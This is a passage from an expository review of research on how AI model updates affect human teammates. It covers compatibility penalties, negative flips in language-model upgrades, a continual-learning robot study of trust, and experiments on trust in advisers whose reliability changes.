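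They also tried penalizing the new version for departing from the old one's probabilities, either everywhere or only where the old one was right. On all three tasks, both methods did worse than the penalty for new errors. Copying the probabilities everywhere also teaches the new version the old one's mistakes.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. As they raised λ_c, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, each further gain in compatibility required a larger loss. Retraining had raised the area under the curve by between 0.04 and 0.14, depending on the task and the type of classifier. A developer should never have to give up more than that gain, because keeping the old version would give perfect compatibility.

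Nobody in this study worked with a classifier trained with the compatibility penalty. The players worked with updates that the researchers had designed by hand, and the researchers tested the penalty separately on stored data. The game shows that compatibility can matter to a team, and the data show that developers can gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. The claim that the penalty would help a real doctor or judge is an inference from these two results. Any benefit would also depend on the job. Bansal notes that mental models matter less where people can quickly check a recommendation, so a developer there has little reason to give up accuracy for compatibility.

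A developer could instead keep the update unchanged and teach users what is different, for instance with the side-by-side demonstrations that Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Bansal and colleagues saw such teaching as a complement to compatible updates. They doubted that experts would retrain after every release, or that developers could always summarise the changes in terms people understand.

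### Fitting the update to one user

When a score counts every case equally, an update may score well but be less accurate on the cases a specialist sees most. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical doctor who mostly examines moles on the face. An update raises a cancer classifier's overall accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, which helps most of the hospital, but lowers its accuracy on faces to 60 percent, which makes it worse for her.

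Martinez and colleagues extended the training objective so that errors on cases from one user's history could count for more. Their objective has separate weights for the whole dataset, the user's own cases, and the parts of each that the old model got right. They tried nine combinations of weights, including the unpersonalised method as a baseline, and picked the best for each user on data held back from training. They scored each combination by the area under its curve of accuracy against compatibility, so a higher score means the developer gives up less accuracy for the same compatibility.

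The method improved on the baseline by an average of 22.7 and 21.3 percent on two sets of student exercises, 12.7 percent on census data and 4.7 percent on criminal records. One student's score improved by 307 percent, but in each set of exercises the method lowered the scores of three of the ten students listed, by up to 12 percent. In the first set, it tended to help most when a student's history differed sharply from everyone else's. A user whose cases resemble the whole dataset has less to gain, because the general update already suits them.

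These "users" were also unlike the doctor. The classifier predicted whether the students would answer questions correctly, and the students did not rely on its advice. In the census and criminal data, the researchers personalised towards groups, such as husbands or people of one race. The results show that developers can shift errors away from chosen parts of a dataset, but not how a person would respond. The method also depends on a user's future cases resembling past ones, so the doctor would lose its protection if she began to examine backs. And if each doctor had her own version, a colleague who covered her shift would face the problem that the Defense Science Board's proposal for crew-specific software raises.

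### Trust or an outdated mental model

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a blog post by members of the research team, describes incompatible updates as "violating human trust". The game recorded whether players accepted Marvin's labels and how much they earned, which are measures of reliance and team performance, not of trust as an attitude. The formal definitions treat trust as a function that marks whether the person expects the AI to be right in each case, which is closer to a mental model.

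The best explanation for the drop in score right after the update is that players' trust did not fall soon enough. They kept accepting labels for boxes that the old Marvin had handled well. If they had become suspicious of every label at cycle 75 and pressed compute each time, they would have earned nothing from then on but also lost nothing to the new errors.

Trust in the broader sense may still have fallen later, as losses mounted. Martinez and colleagues write that their doctor may miss the drop in accuracy on faces and keep accepting bad advice, or notice it and start to doubt the system's other predictions as well. Her results would be worse either way, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from a team score. They could do so from acceptance rates reported separately for each kind of box. A player who had only revised her mental model would start rejecting just the boxes that Marvin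 now mislabels, while one who had lost trust would also start rejecting boxes that Marvin had always labelled correctly. A short trust questionnaire before and after cycle 75 would have helped too.

Averages can also hide the difference between people who revise their expectations and people who don't. To separate inertia from learning, *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who had each worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. If average expectations move halfway towards the machine's new accuracy after an update, everyone may have moved halfway, or half the users may have adjusted fully and the rest not at all. In the second case, warning the users who haven't adjusted would do more good than slowing the release for everyone.

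The study therefore offers only indirect evidence on whether change erodes trust, but much stronger evidence that change can harm a team while trust stays the same.

### New errors in language models

Later researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured how often a new model failed on questions its predecessor had answered correctly. This rate equals one minus compatibility. They studied five updates within families of open-weight language models. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between late 2023 and April 2025.

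On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points. The old model had answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. The new one got 365 of those (29.3 percent) wrong, but correctly answered about 430 that the old model had missed. A user who looked only at the overall score would have seen a small improvement and missed the new errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same update lost only 2.6 percent of the previously correct answers. The worst result came from an update of the Mistral model, which lost 55.2 percent of its correct answers on a harder mathematics test while its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

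Not all of these losses would upset a user's expectations. On the multiple-choice tests, the old model had little confidence in most of the lost answers, and some were probably lucky guesses. People are less likely to have learned to rely on a model where it was guessing. On code and harder mathematics, the old model's confidence predicted much less well which answers the new one would lose. The models are also small by current standards and did not use extended reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

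Going back to the old version also creates new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of six model families on judging whether documents are relevant to a search. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgements, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. A different prompt produced much higher losses in nearly every family, so a developer has to measure compatibility on the task and with the prompts that people use.

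An agent's behaviour can also change when its developer leaves the language model unchanged. *RAGFlip* (2026) measured the new errors that appear when a developer replaces the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to use.

### Later ways to limit new errors

Several newer methods build on the penalty idea. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes one that caps the rate of negative flips and approximates that cap in training by having the new model learn partly from the old one's outputs. *RAGFlip* cites work by Schumann and colleagues, who blended the weights of the old and new models to reduce negative flips while keeping the update's gains. For image classifiers that have to learn new categories, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that trains the new version to preserve the margin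 by which the old version scored the correct category above the others. If an update shrinks that margin, a slight shift can turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

Other developers keep the old version running and choose between its answer and the new one case by case. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests to the old model. In the three examples they reported, signals based on differences between the versions caught 27 to 31 percent of the negative flips. But the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, so accuracy clearly improved in only one example, by 1.8 points. Users of such a system would also have to form expectations about two models, without necessarily knowing which had answered.

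The abstention paper limits the update to giving an existing model the ability to decline questions, and sets the threshold for declining by how many correct answers the model would lose. The updated model may decline a question it used to answer correctly, but it won't answer that question wrongly. This kind of incompatibility is safer for a human teammate because she can see the refusal and knows to do the work herself.

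The same problem is harder with robots, because updates change what they do as well as what they recommend. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes ROBO-COP, a system that collects experience during use, trains candidate policies and evaluates them before adopting one. Across ten tasks, it put off training on the three where the robot already succeeded at least 80 percent of the time, and it adopted a new policy on six. On those six, its success rate averaged 11.3 percentage points above that of a robot with a frozen policy. In one comparison, its success rate fluctuated after the first update, then reached 76 percent over the final 25 trials, compared with 60 percent for the frozen robot and 52 percent for a robot that updated on a fixed schedule.

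Leaving reliable skills alone is good for compatibility because people are most likely to have stopped checking those skills. The fluctuation is less reassuring, since a person working beside the robot during that time would have had expectations formed on the old policy. The researchers measured the robot's success, not anyone's trust. Success rates also don't show whether a new policy failed in situations the old one had handled.

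Forgetting old skills is the extreme case of an incompatible update, and robot policies built on large pretrained models may forget fewer of them. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports this for models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

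## A household robot that forgot what it was taught

People's trust in a household robot fell by one point on a five-point scale when it kept forgetting the objects they had taught it. Trust fell much less when the robot remembered its earlier lessons. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) had 60 people each teach a robot 25 objects over five sessions. Unlike the players in Bansal and colleagues' game, these participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every session.

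### Five sessions with a Fetch

The Fetch is a wheeled robot with a camera and one arm. In this study it stayed at a table and used its arm only to point. In each session, the participant put five new objects in front of the camera, typed a name for each on a tablet and saved as many pictures as she liked. The robot announced that it was learning and then that it had finished. To test the robot, she put a few objects from that session or earlier ones on the table and typed the name of one. The robot pointed to its choice or said that it could not find the object. She could then reteach anything it had got wrong.

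Each session lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and the five sessions spanned 25 days on average. From the third session on, participants could bring up to two of their own objects to each session. All 60 participants were students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, aged 18 to 37, and about a third were familiar with robot programming.

Before the first session, an experimenter demonstrated the process with a blue cup. The robot learned nothing during this demonstration, but it found the cup every time, according to *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same 60 people. Seeing this success before they taught the robot anything may have raised the students' expectations.

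### Three ways to learn a new object

The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each of three learning methods. All three methods began with a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Fine-tuning trains the network only on the latest session's pictures, adjusting its weights until it names them correctly. Suppose a student teaches the robot to recognise a honey jar in the first session and a banana in the second. The second round of training includes no pictures of the jar, so it can overwrite the weights the network needs to recognise it. The robot then can't recognise the jar after learning the banana, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. The robot retained some old lessons by accident. For example, if a student used the name "cup" for both a green cup in the first session and a red cup in the second, the robot could still find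 the green one.

Centroid-based concept learning keeps the network's weights fixed. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features. The method groups the lists for each object into clusters and stores the average of each cluster, called a centroid. To identify the object in a new picture, it finds the nearest centroids and takes a weighted vote among their objects.

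If each list had only two numbers, honey might have a centroid at (2, 8) and banana at (7, 3). A new picture at (3, 7) is 1.4 units from honey and 5.7 from banana, so the robot answers "honey". Learning the banana added a centroid without moving the one for honey, but a new object can still cause errors. If the student later taught the robot a yellow cup with a centroid at (3, 6), that centroid would be the closest to the picture, and the robot would probably mistake the honey for the cup.

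Full retraining, which the researchers call joint training, stores every picture from every session and trains on all of them each time. Researchers usually treat it as the upper limit for continual learning because it always has the old data. But by the fifth session it took 20 to 30 seconds to learn, while the centroid method took less than one second.

### Accuracy and trust over the five sessions

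Accuracy is the share of requests for which the robot found the right object. The trust score is the average of six items, each rated from 1 to 5. The items come from a scale of cognition-based trust, which reflects people's reasoned judgement of a machine more than their feelings about it. The accuracy figures in the table come from the 2024 paper and the trust scores from the 2023 one.

| Session | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: trust | Centroids: accuracy | Centroids: trust | Full retraining: accuracy | Full retraining: trust |
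|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2.52 | 53% | 3.07 | 59% | 2.85 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.92 | 54% | 3.09 | 61% | 2.99 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.66 | 54% | 2.76 | 48% | 2.49 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.75 | 53% | 2.64 | 46% | 2.41 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.51 | 55% | 2.74 | 51% | 2.61 |

The students chose which objects to test, so the recorded accuracy isn't the share of all 25 objects that the robot knew. It probably understates how much the fine-tuned robot forgot, because many students with that robot tested more new objects than old ones in later sessions. For example, if by the fifth session the robot could find half of the five newest objects and none of the other 20, its accuracy across all 25 would be 10 percent. Leaving aside lucky guesses and shared names, it would reach the recorded 26 percent only if about half the requests were for the newest five.

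Ayub and colleagues compared the scores with Wilcoxon rank-sum tests, which suit ratings that don't follow a bell curve, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Trust in the fine-tuned robot was significantly lower in every later session than in the first (p = 0.026 for the second session and 0.00025 for the fifth). With centroids, only the drop from the first session to the fourth was significant (p = 0.037), and with full retraining, trust did not change significantly. Trust in the fine-tuned robot averaged 1.88 over all sessions, compared with 2.86 for centroids and 2.67 for full retraining (p < 0.0001 for both differences). Centroids and full retraining did not differ significantly.

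Students rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7 after the first and last sessions. The fine-tuned robot's rating fell from 4.72 to 3.27. In the last session, the centroid robot scored 4.49 (p = 0.0065 against fine-tuning) and the fully retrained one 4.63 (p = 0.0013). The groups had not differed significantly in the first session. Usability, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 73.3 to 59.0 with fine-tuning (p = 0.007) and did not change significantly with the other two methods. Ratings of the robot's warmth and the discomfort it caused did not differ between methods or sessions.

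Workload stayed low, at 26 to 28 out of 100 for all three methods. Forgetting might have added to the workload if more students had tried to correct the robot, but only 11 of the 60 ever retaught an object from an earlier session.

The loss of trust in the fine-tuned robot was mostly warranted, because it had become worse at finding things. Students still had good reason to trust it with the newest objects, and some seem to have understood this. One told the interviewers that "it only recognizes the things that you teach immediately". The questionnaire covered the robot as a whole, so it could not capture this distinction.

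The students also had little at stake, since nobody was harmed if the robot pointed to the wrong mug. Their scores probably reflect what they thought of the robot's abilities more than their willingness to depend on it. In the interviews, one student suggested that the robot could help a grandmother with dementia tell pill bottles apart, where a mistake could do serious harm.

### The robot that kept every picture

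Trust in the fully retrained robot fell too, from 2.99 in the second session to 2.41 in the fourth, before recovering slightly. Its accuracy followed the same pattern, so the simplest explanation is that students noticed it making more mistakes. The 2023 paper describes the fall in accuracy as significant, but the 2024 paper found a significant fall from the first session only for fine-tuning.

Trust may have declined without the rank-sum test detecting it. That test treats the scores from two sessions as if they came from different people. A paired test, which compares each person's two scores, could have detected a smaller change among 20 students.

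Ayub and colleagues suggest that the robot that kept all its data got worse because full retraining needs many pictures of each object, and students supplied about five. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same method had reached about 90 percent accuracy in the researchers' own tests with five pictures per object. The order of the objects may also have contributed, since the third session introduced a mug, a fork, a fine-tipped marker and a plate, which resembled the two cups, spoon, thicker marker and bowl the robot already knew. But the centroid robot was taught the same objects in the same order and its accuracy held steady, so the two methods probably handled similar objects differently.

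Waiting may also have annoyed people. The researchers used software to score how positive the interview answers were, from –1 to 1. When asked what they thought of the robot, students whose robot used full retraining averaged 0.48, about the same as those with fine-tuning (0.55) and well below those with centroids (0.81). The researchers suspect that the longer training time lowered the score. This software measures tone only crudely, but the result is consistent with full retraining taking far longer than the centroid method and being no more accurate by the end.

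Trust in the centroid robot is harder to explain, because it fell from 3.09 to 2.76 between the second and third sessions while accuracy stayed at 54 percent. The evidence for a lasting decline is weak. *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues), an earlier report on the 40 students who used the first two methods, found no significant change in this group. If the decline was real, one cause may be that the same accuracy produces more failures as the number of objects grows. A robot that is right about half the time fails on two or three of the first five objects, but on about 12 of 25. The novelty may also have worn off, since some students said the first session was the most exciting.

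### Why laboratory tests were too optimistic

The centroid and full retraining methods had both reached about 90 percent accuracy when researchers taught them 22 objects over 11 sessions. With the students, both reached roughly 50 percent. The comparison is inexact because the objects differed, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

Researchers took exactly five pictures of each object, and the students took a similar number on average, 4.4 with centroids and 4.8 with full retraining. However, the students varied widely, so some objects had only a picture or two while others had many. The students also tested the robot in ways that a fixed set of pictures would not. One student turned the objects to a new angle after teaching and found that the robot no longer recognised them.

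The names students chose also caused trouble. Students gave the red cup 15 different names. Of the 60 students, 16 used one name for at least two objects, and 13 gave a single object more than one name (the two groups may overlap). One student called the glue "Tom", forgot, and later asked the robot to find Tom, and it pointed to the glue. A benchmark gives each object one correct label, so it can't test whether a robot copes with someone who calls two cups and a mug "cup".

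Benchmarks also usually teach each object once, but 33 of the 60 students retaught at least one object in the same session after the robot got it wrong. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) examined how the first 40 students taught. Those with programming experience seemed to work harder when the fine-tuned robot got worse, saving 11.5 pictures per object in the fifth session, compared with 3.1 for the other students. The extra pictures made no clear difference to accuracy. Fine-tuning used them only for the objects in that session, so they could not help the robot recognize older objects again.

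A developer who relied on the benchmark would therefore overestimate how well the robot works in use. The robot would disappoint people even before it forgot anything, and only fine-tuning would then make it much worse.

### Did learning cost trust, or did errors?

All three robots learned new objects in every session, but trust in only one of them fell sharply, so learning alone does not explain the loss. The size of the difference between groups should be interpreted cautiously, because the fine-tuning group already trusted its robot less after the first session (2.52, compared with 3.07 for the centroid group, p = 0.023). The two robots were about equally accurate at that point and had no earlier objects to forget, so this initial gap may be due to chance differences between the participants in each group.

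Comparing how far trust fell is fairer than comparing its final levels. Between the first and last sessions, trust dropped by 1.01 points with fine-tuning, 0.33 with centroids and 0.24 with full retraining. Forgetting thus accounts for an extra drop of roughly 0.7 points, rather than the full 1.2-point gap between fine-tuning and centroids in the last session.

The experiment can't show whether forgetting is worse for trust than other errors, because the fine-tuned robot's inaccuracy came from forgetting. Researchers would need to compare it with a robot that was also right 26 percent of the time but failed equally often on old and new objects. People might forgive that robot more readily, since it would never lose something they had spent time teaching it. Or they might trust it less, because they couldn't predict which objects it would find.

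In interviews, students complained that the robot was unreliable about as often with fine-tuning (28 mentions) as with centroids (30) and full retraining (34). They called it forgetful 22 times with fine-tuning, once with centroids and five times with full retraining. This suggests that they could recognise forgetting as a distinct fault, although one student wondered whether to blame the robot or their own teaching.

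A more basic gap is that no group used a robot that never learned. Ayub and colleagues rejected this comparison as trivial because they expected people to dislike such a robot. They also saw no way to train a robot beforehand, since students could choose their own names and bring their own objects.

Other research suggests that the comparison would not be trivial. The team cites a 2023 experiment by Chi and Malle, in which people's trust grew as they taught a simulated robot that followed a script and learned nothing. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies, a robot's scripted gaze and movements led people to adapt their teaching, although the teaching did not change what the robot knew. People judge from a robot's behavior whether it has learned, and they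 can be wrong.

In one workable comparison, students would teach the robot five objects in the first session, and researchers would then turn off its learning. The students would return four times to test it on those five objects. If trust fell by about 0.3 points, as it did with centroids, the cause would probably be repeated contact with an unreliable robot. If trust held steady, researchers could ask whether continued learning had caused the small decline in the other groups, perhaps by leading people to expect improvements that didn't happen.

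### Robots that learn outside the laboratory

Ayub's team planned to repeat the study in a smart home and with older adults, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. Older adults matter because many of the students thought the robot would suit them, while in 23 interview responses students said they did not want one themselves. Students may also be a poor guide to how older adults would teach a robot. *Developing Design Guidelines for Older Adults with Robot Learning from Demonstration*, by Hedlund-Botti, Seelam and colleagues, compared older and younger adults who taught a robot by showing it what to do, and described disparities in how well the robot performed and how usable people found it.

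The learning methods have advanced faster. *Interactive Continual Learning Architecture for Long-Term Personalization of Home Service Robots* (2024) describes a Fetch robot that learned 20 household objects and two home contexts over two months without catastrophic forgetting, then searched for objects and fetched them. The study was a proof of concept and did not test users' trust. In 2025, researchers at Stony Brook and MIT presented another method for robots that keep learning from their owners, according to Stony Brook University's *Robots that Learn on the Job* (2025).

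Teaching can also make a robot worse without making it forget. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm in everyday language over several stages. With existing methods, the robot gradually picked up irrelevant details that it treated as part of what the person wanted, and its performance declined. A new method, FLEX, kept performance high. Participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the older methods made it move erratically, so they were never at risk from a robot their corrections had made worse.

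Recent studies of people living with robots have mostly examined other questions. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), eight families spent about four days with a robot that gave reminders from a preset plan. *Co-STAR* (2026) tested a robot that delivered dementia therapy at home for a week. Participants thought it less competent when its replies felt scripted, and one said, "It can't think...it's a machine". A robot that doesn't learn can evidently lose credibility by failing to adapt, which is another reason to include one in an experiment on learning.

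Trust can also change over weeks as people come to understand a robot better. Blind participants used a navigation robot in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026). Some grew more confident, which they attributed to familiarity with the robot's movements and descriptions. Others' confidence stayed the same or fell in the third week.

The closest successor to Ayub's experiment is still at the planning stage. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, will ask people who care for older adults, including nurses, relatives and neighbours, to teach a pair of robot arms in a realistic home at Georgia Tech. Some participants will come twice and others three times, to test the effect of an extra visit with training videos. The researchers will measure trust and workload, and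 compare how well each person thinks the robot performs with how well it does. That comparison would show whether trust is calibrated as the robot learns, which the Waterloo questionnaires could not. But every participant's robot will learn, so this study will also lack a comparison with a robot that stays the same.

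## Whether people notice that a machine has improved or got worse

The students who taught the household robot could see when it pointed to the wrong object. People who use other machines often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they may keep distrusting a machine that has improved or relying on one that has got worse.

### Trust in an adviser that kept improving

In an experiment at Dalhousie University, people's trust in an automated adviser fell while the adviser improved from guessing to perfect accuracy. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) showed 98 people pictures of blue and orange squares and asked which colour covered more of each. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49 and each picture appeared for only 1.2 seconds. The adviser gave its own answer before each picture appeared.

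Each participant judged 300 pictures in six blocks of 50. For 53 people, the adviser was right 50 percent of the time in the first block and improved by ten percentage points per block until it reached 100 percent. For the other 45, it started at 100 percent and got worse at the same rate. After every ten pictures, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they could trust the adviser.

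Trust fell in both groups. People with the worsening adviser kept their initial trust for a while and then lost it, roughly in line with its accuracy. Trust in the improving adviser fell steadily, even though participants gave more correct answers as it improved and so had evidently followed at least some of its advice.

Nobody told participants which answers were right, and a 51 to 49 split is hard to check by eye. In a blog post, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the experiment, suggests that people who start with a poor adviser decide its advice isn't worth considering, stop checking it, and never discover that it has improved. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants scored higher as the adviser improved, which wouldn't have happened if they had ignored it. People may also override a good machine for reasons other than mistrust. In a press release from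 idw, a German science news service, the researcher de Véricourt argues that people may fail to learn how to use a machine well if they judge it only by whether its predictions were correct.

The adviser's initial accuracy seems to matter. In a second experiment, 49 new participants had an adviser that was right 70 percent of the time at first, reached 100 percent in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues therefore suggest that a machine meant to improve in use should be about 70 percent reliable when people first use it. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues had also identified 70 percent accuracy as a likely threshold between falling and rising trust.

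The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks. The Dalhousie researchers recruited the 70 percent group separately instead of assigning people at random. In the first block, this group trusted its adviser less than the earlier group had trusted one that was only guessing. Rising trust also didn't lead people to use the adviser fully. Their accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 percent, even in the last three blocks, when the adviser was always right and they still overruled it on at least 15 percent of the pictures.

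Later experiments from the same university measured behaviour more directly. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 online workers who gave an answer before they saw the advice, so the researchers could count how often people switched to the adviser's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Trust stayed flat whether the adviser improved from 50 to 100 percent or declined from 100 to 50. Switching tended to become more common with the improving adviser and less common with the worsening one. The difference between the two trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

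This small change in behaviour doesn't prove that anyone noticed a change in the adviser. When a good adviser disagrees with a person, the person is usually wrong and was probably already unsure of their answer. So as the adviser improves, people may switch to its answers more often, even if their opinion of it stays the same.

Showing people the correct answers didn't make their trust follow the adviser's accuracy either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) ran the task with another 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every picture. People whose adviser started out perfect trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even in the last block, when the first group's adviser was only guessing and the other group's was always right. The statistical test appears to count each person's blocks as separate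 observations, so it may overstate how certain this difference is.

### How single successes and failures change expectations

In other experiments, people did track a machine's accuracy. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students at the University of Western Australia classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next answer would be right. In most conditions, the adviser's accuracy changed without warning. In one, it dropped from 90 to 30 percent and later returned to 90. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true accuracy, but they lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The estimates depended heavily on whether the adviser's most recent answer had been right.

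Holland and Neyedli's participants also received feedback after every decision, so feedback alone doesn't explain why only the students tracked the changes. The students had to predict the adviser's next answer each time, while Holland and Neyedli's participants rated their trust once every ten pictures. A person may revise a specific prediction about a machine without changing her general attitude towards it. Some of the changes the students saw were also much more abrupt.

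Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how people form such estimates. In one of them, the delta rule, a person corrects her estimate by a fixed fraction of her latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how fast she learns. Suppose α is 0.1 and she expects the adviser to be right 90 percent of the time. A correct answer raises her estimate to 91 percent, but a mistake lowers it to 81 percent. Under this rule, when people already trust a machine, its mistakes change their estimate more than its successes do. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (2021) reports a similar asymmetry among people who worked with a robot on five batteries in turn. When the robot was always reliable, trust rose significantly after the second battery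 and then only slowly. When it was always unreliable, trust fell significantly at most steps.

A Bayesian model instead gives every experience equal weight. *The Belief Update Gate*, the reanalysis of people's expectations of an AI, uses this version as its benchmark:

expected accuracy = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's starting expectation and S is the number of observations it counts as. The counts c and f are the machine's correct and wrong answers since then. If someone starts at 80 percent and S is 10, one mistake lowers her expectation to 8/11, or 73 percent. If she had first seen 100 answers, 80 of them right, the same mistake would lower it only from 80 to 79 percent. Long experience with the old version can therefore make her slow to notice that an update has changed the machine.

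People follow neither rule smoothly. In 67.3 percent of cases in *The Belief Update Gate*, people reported exactly the same expectation after feedback as before it. When they did revise it, they moved it, on average, almost as far as the Bayesian benchmark. The size of the surprise predicted whether they revised it. Some of the unchanged answers may reflect rounding or fatigue. But the pattern resembles another model that Strickland and colleagues compared, in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong and then change it in one jump. Someone who learns this way might take a long time to notice that a machine is gradually improving or getting worse.

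### The order of strong and weak partners

A person's trust also depends on what she experienced just before. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an autonomous searcher. Of the three searchers, each a different colour, one reported all the odd circles it had passed over, another half of them and the third a fifth. Participants had to work this out for themselves. Each round lasted 20 seconds, too short for anyone to search the whole grid alone. One group met all three searchers in quick succession over 63 rounds, while the other spent 21 rounds with each searcher before moving on to the next.

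The order made little difference to average trust in each searcher. On a scale from 0 (a person's own lowest rating) to 1 (their highest), the weakest searcher averaged 0.18 in the mixed group and 0.22 in the other, and the strongest averaged 0.53 and 0.57. But ratings rose and fell from round to round in ways that the current searcher's ability couldn't explain. When the researchers added information from earlier rounds to their statistical model, its error in predicting average trust fell from 0.097 to 0.067 for the mixed group and from 0.062 to 0.048 for the other. The researchers suspect that people gave extra weight to recent rounds.

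The experiment doesn't yield a general rule. The model fitted to one group predicted the other group's trust hardly better than ability alone did, and in one direction it did worse. People could also tell from the searchers' colours when their partner had changed, whereas a machine usually looks the same after retraining. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012) is closer to that situation because the change took place within one machine. When the reliability of a remote-controlled vehicle dropped, its drivers lowered its level of autonomy and reported less trust.

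Individuals also differ in how their trust changes over time. Researchers cited by Dekarske and colleagues sorted people by these changes into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a decision tree that predicts a person's type with 70 percent accuracy. The flat averages in the later Dalhousie experiments may hide such differences.

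### Correcting a machine and watching it learn

People who correct a machine's mistakes may trust it less than people who only review its work, even if it improves. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports results from 153 online workers who each reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. The boxes marking human faces in the photographs supposedly came from a detector, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. The detector's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent for some participants, fell by the same steps for others, and stayed at 80 percent for the rest. Everyone saw 18 photographs with mistakes, so these groups differed only in when the mistakes appeared.

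Some participants corrected each mistake by deleting a box or drawing a new one. They believed the detector would learn from their corrections, and waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked whether the detector was right or wrong on each photograph, and expected their answers to go to the researchers at the end.

Whether or not the detector had improved, the participants who made corrections gave lower estimates of its accuracy and reported less trust in it in a questionnaire at the end. Participants noticed the change. Those who saw accuracy rise gave the most positive ratings of how the detector had changed, and those who saw it fall gave the lowest. But the direction of change had no significant effect on trust.

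In the last round, the worsening detector made three times as many mistakes as the improving one, yet trust in the two did not differ significantly. Everyone saw the same number of mistakes over all rounds, so participants may have based their trust on the whole record, which is a poor guide to a machine that changes.

Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a detector more if it improved after their corrections. In human teams, people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input and less when the leader ignores it. To explain the result, the researchers suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort, so people remember it better than the photographs they only approved. The effect was modest. Correcting mistakes accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Participants had to correct every mistake, whereas users of real systems can often choose. Because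 the researchers measured trust only once, they can't show that anyone's trust fell during the experiment.

Seeing a machine learn can make people more willing to rely on it. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human help even when a machine would do better. Participants relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but treated the two differently once they were familiar with an adviser that made mistakes. Showing participants that the adviser could learn offset this effect. Reich and colleagues (2023) also reported that people became more willing to use an algorithm after seeing it learn from its mistakes.

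These findings don't contradict Honeycutt and colleagues' result, because the studies made different comparisons. Berger and colleagues tested the effect of showing that an adviser can learn, while Honeycutt and colleagues tested the effect of correcting a detector. In the latter study, participants who made no corrections saw the same improvements as those who did. The people correcting photographs were also doing extra work for the detector, whereas Berger and colleagues' participants received help with a decision. Berger and colleagues also measured reliance rather than trust. Honeycutt and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's finding that people are more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

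Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid drawing attention to mistakes by having a system learn from what people do, as search engines learn from clicks. This would also make it harder for people to notice that the system had changed. The accountant's agent, for example, learned its ten-euro rule from her approvals without her knowing that she was teaching it.

### Showing people what an update changed

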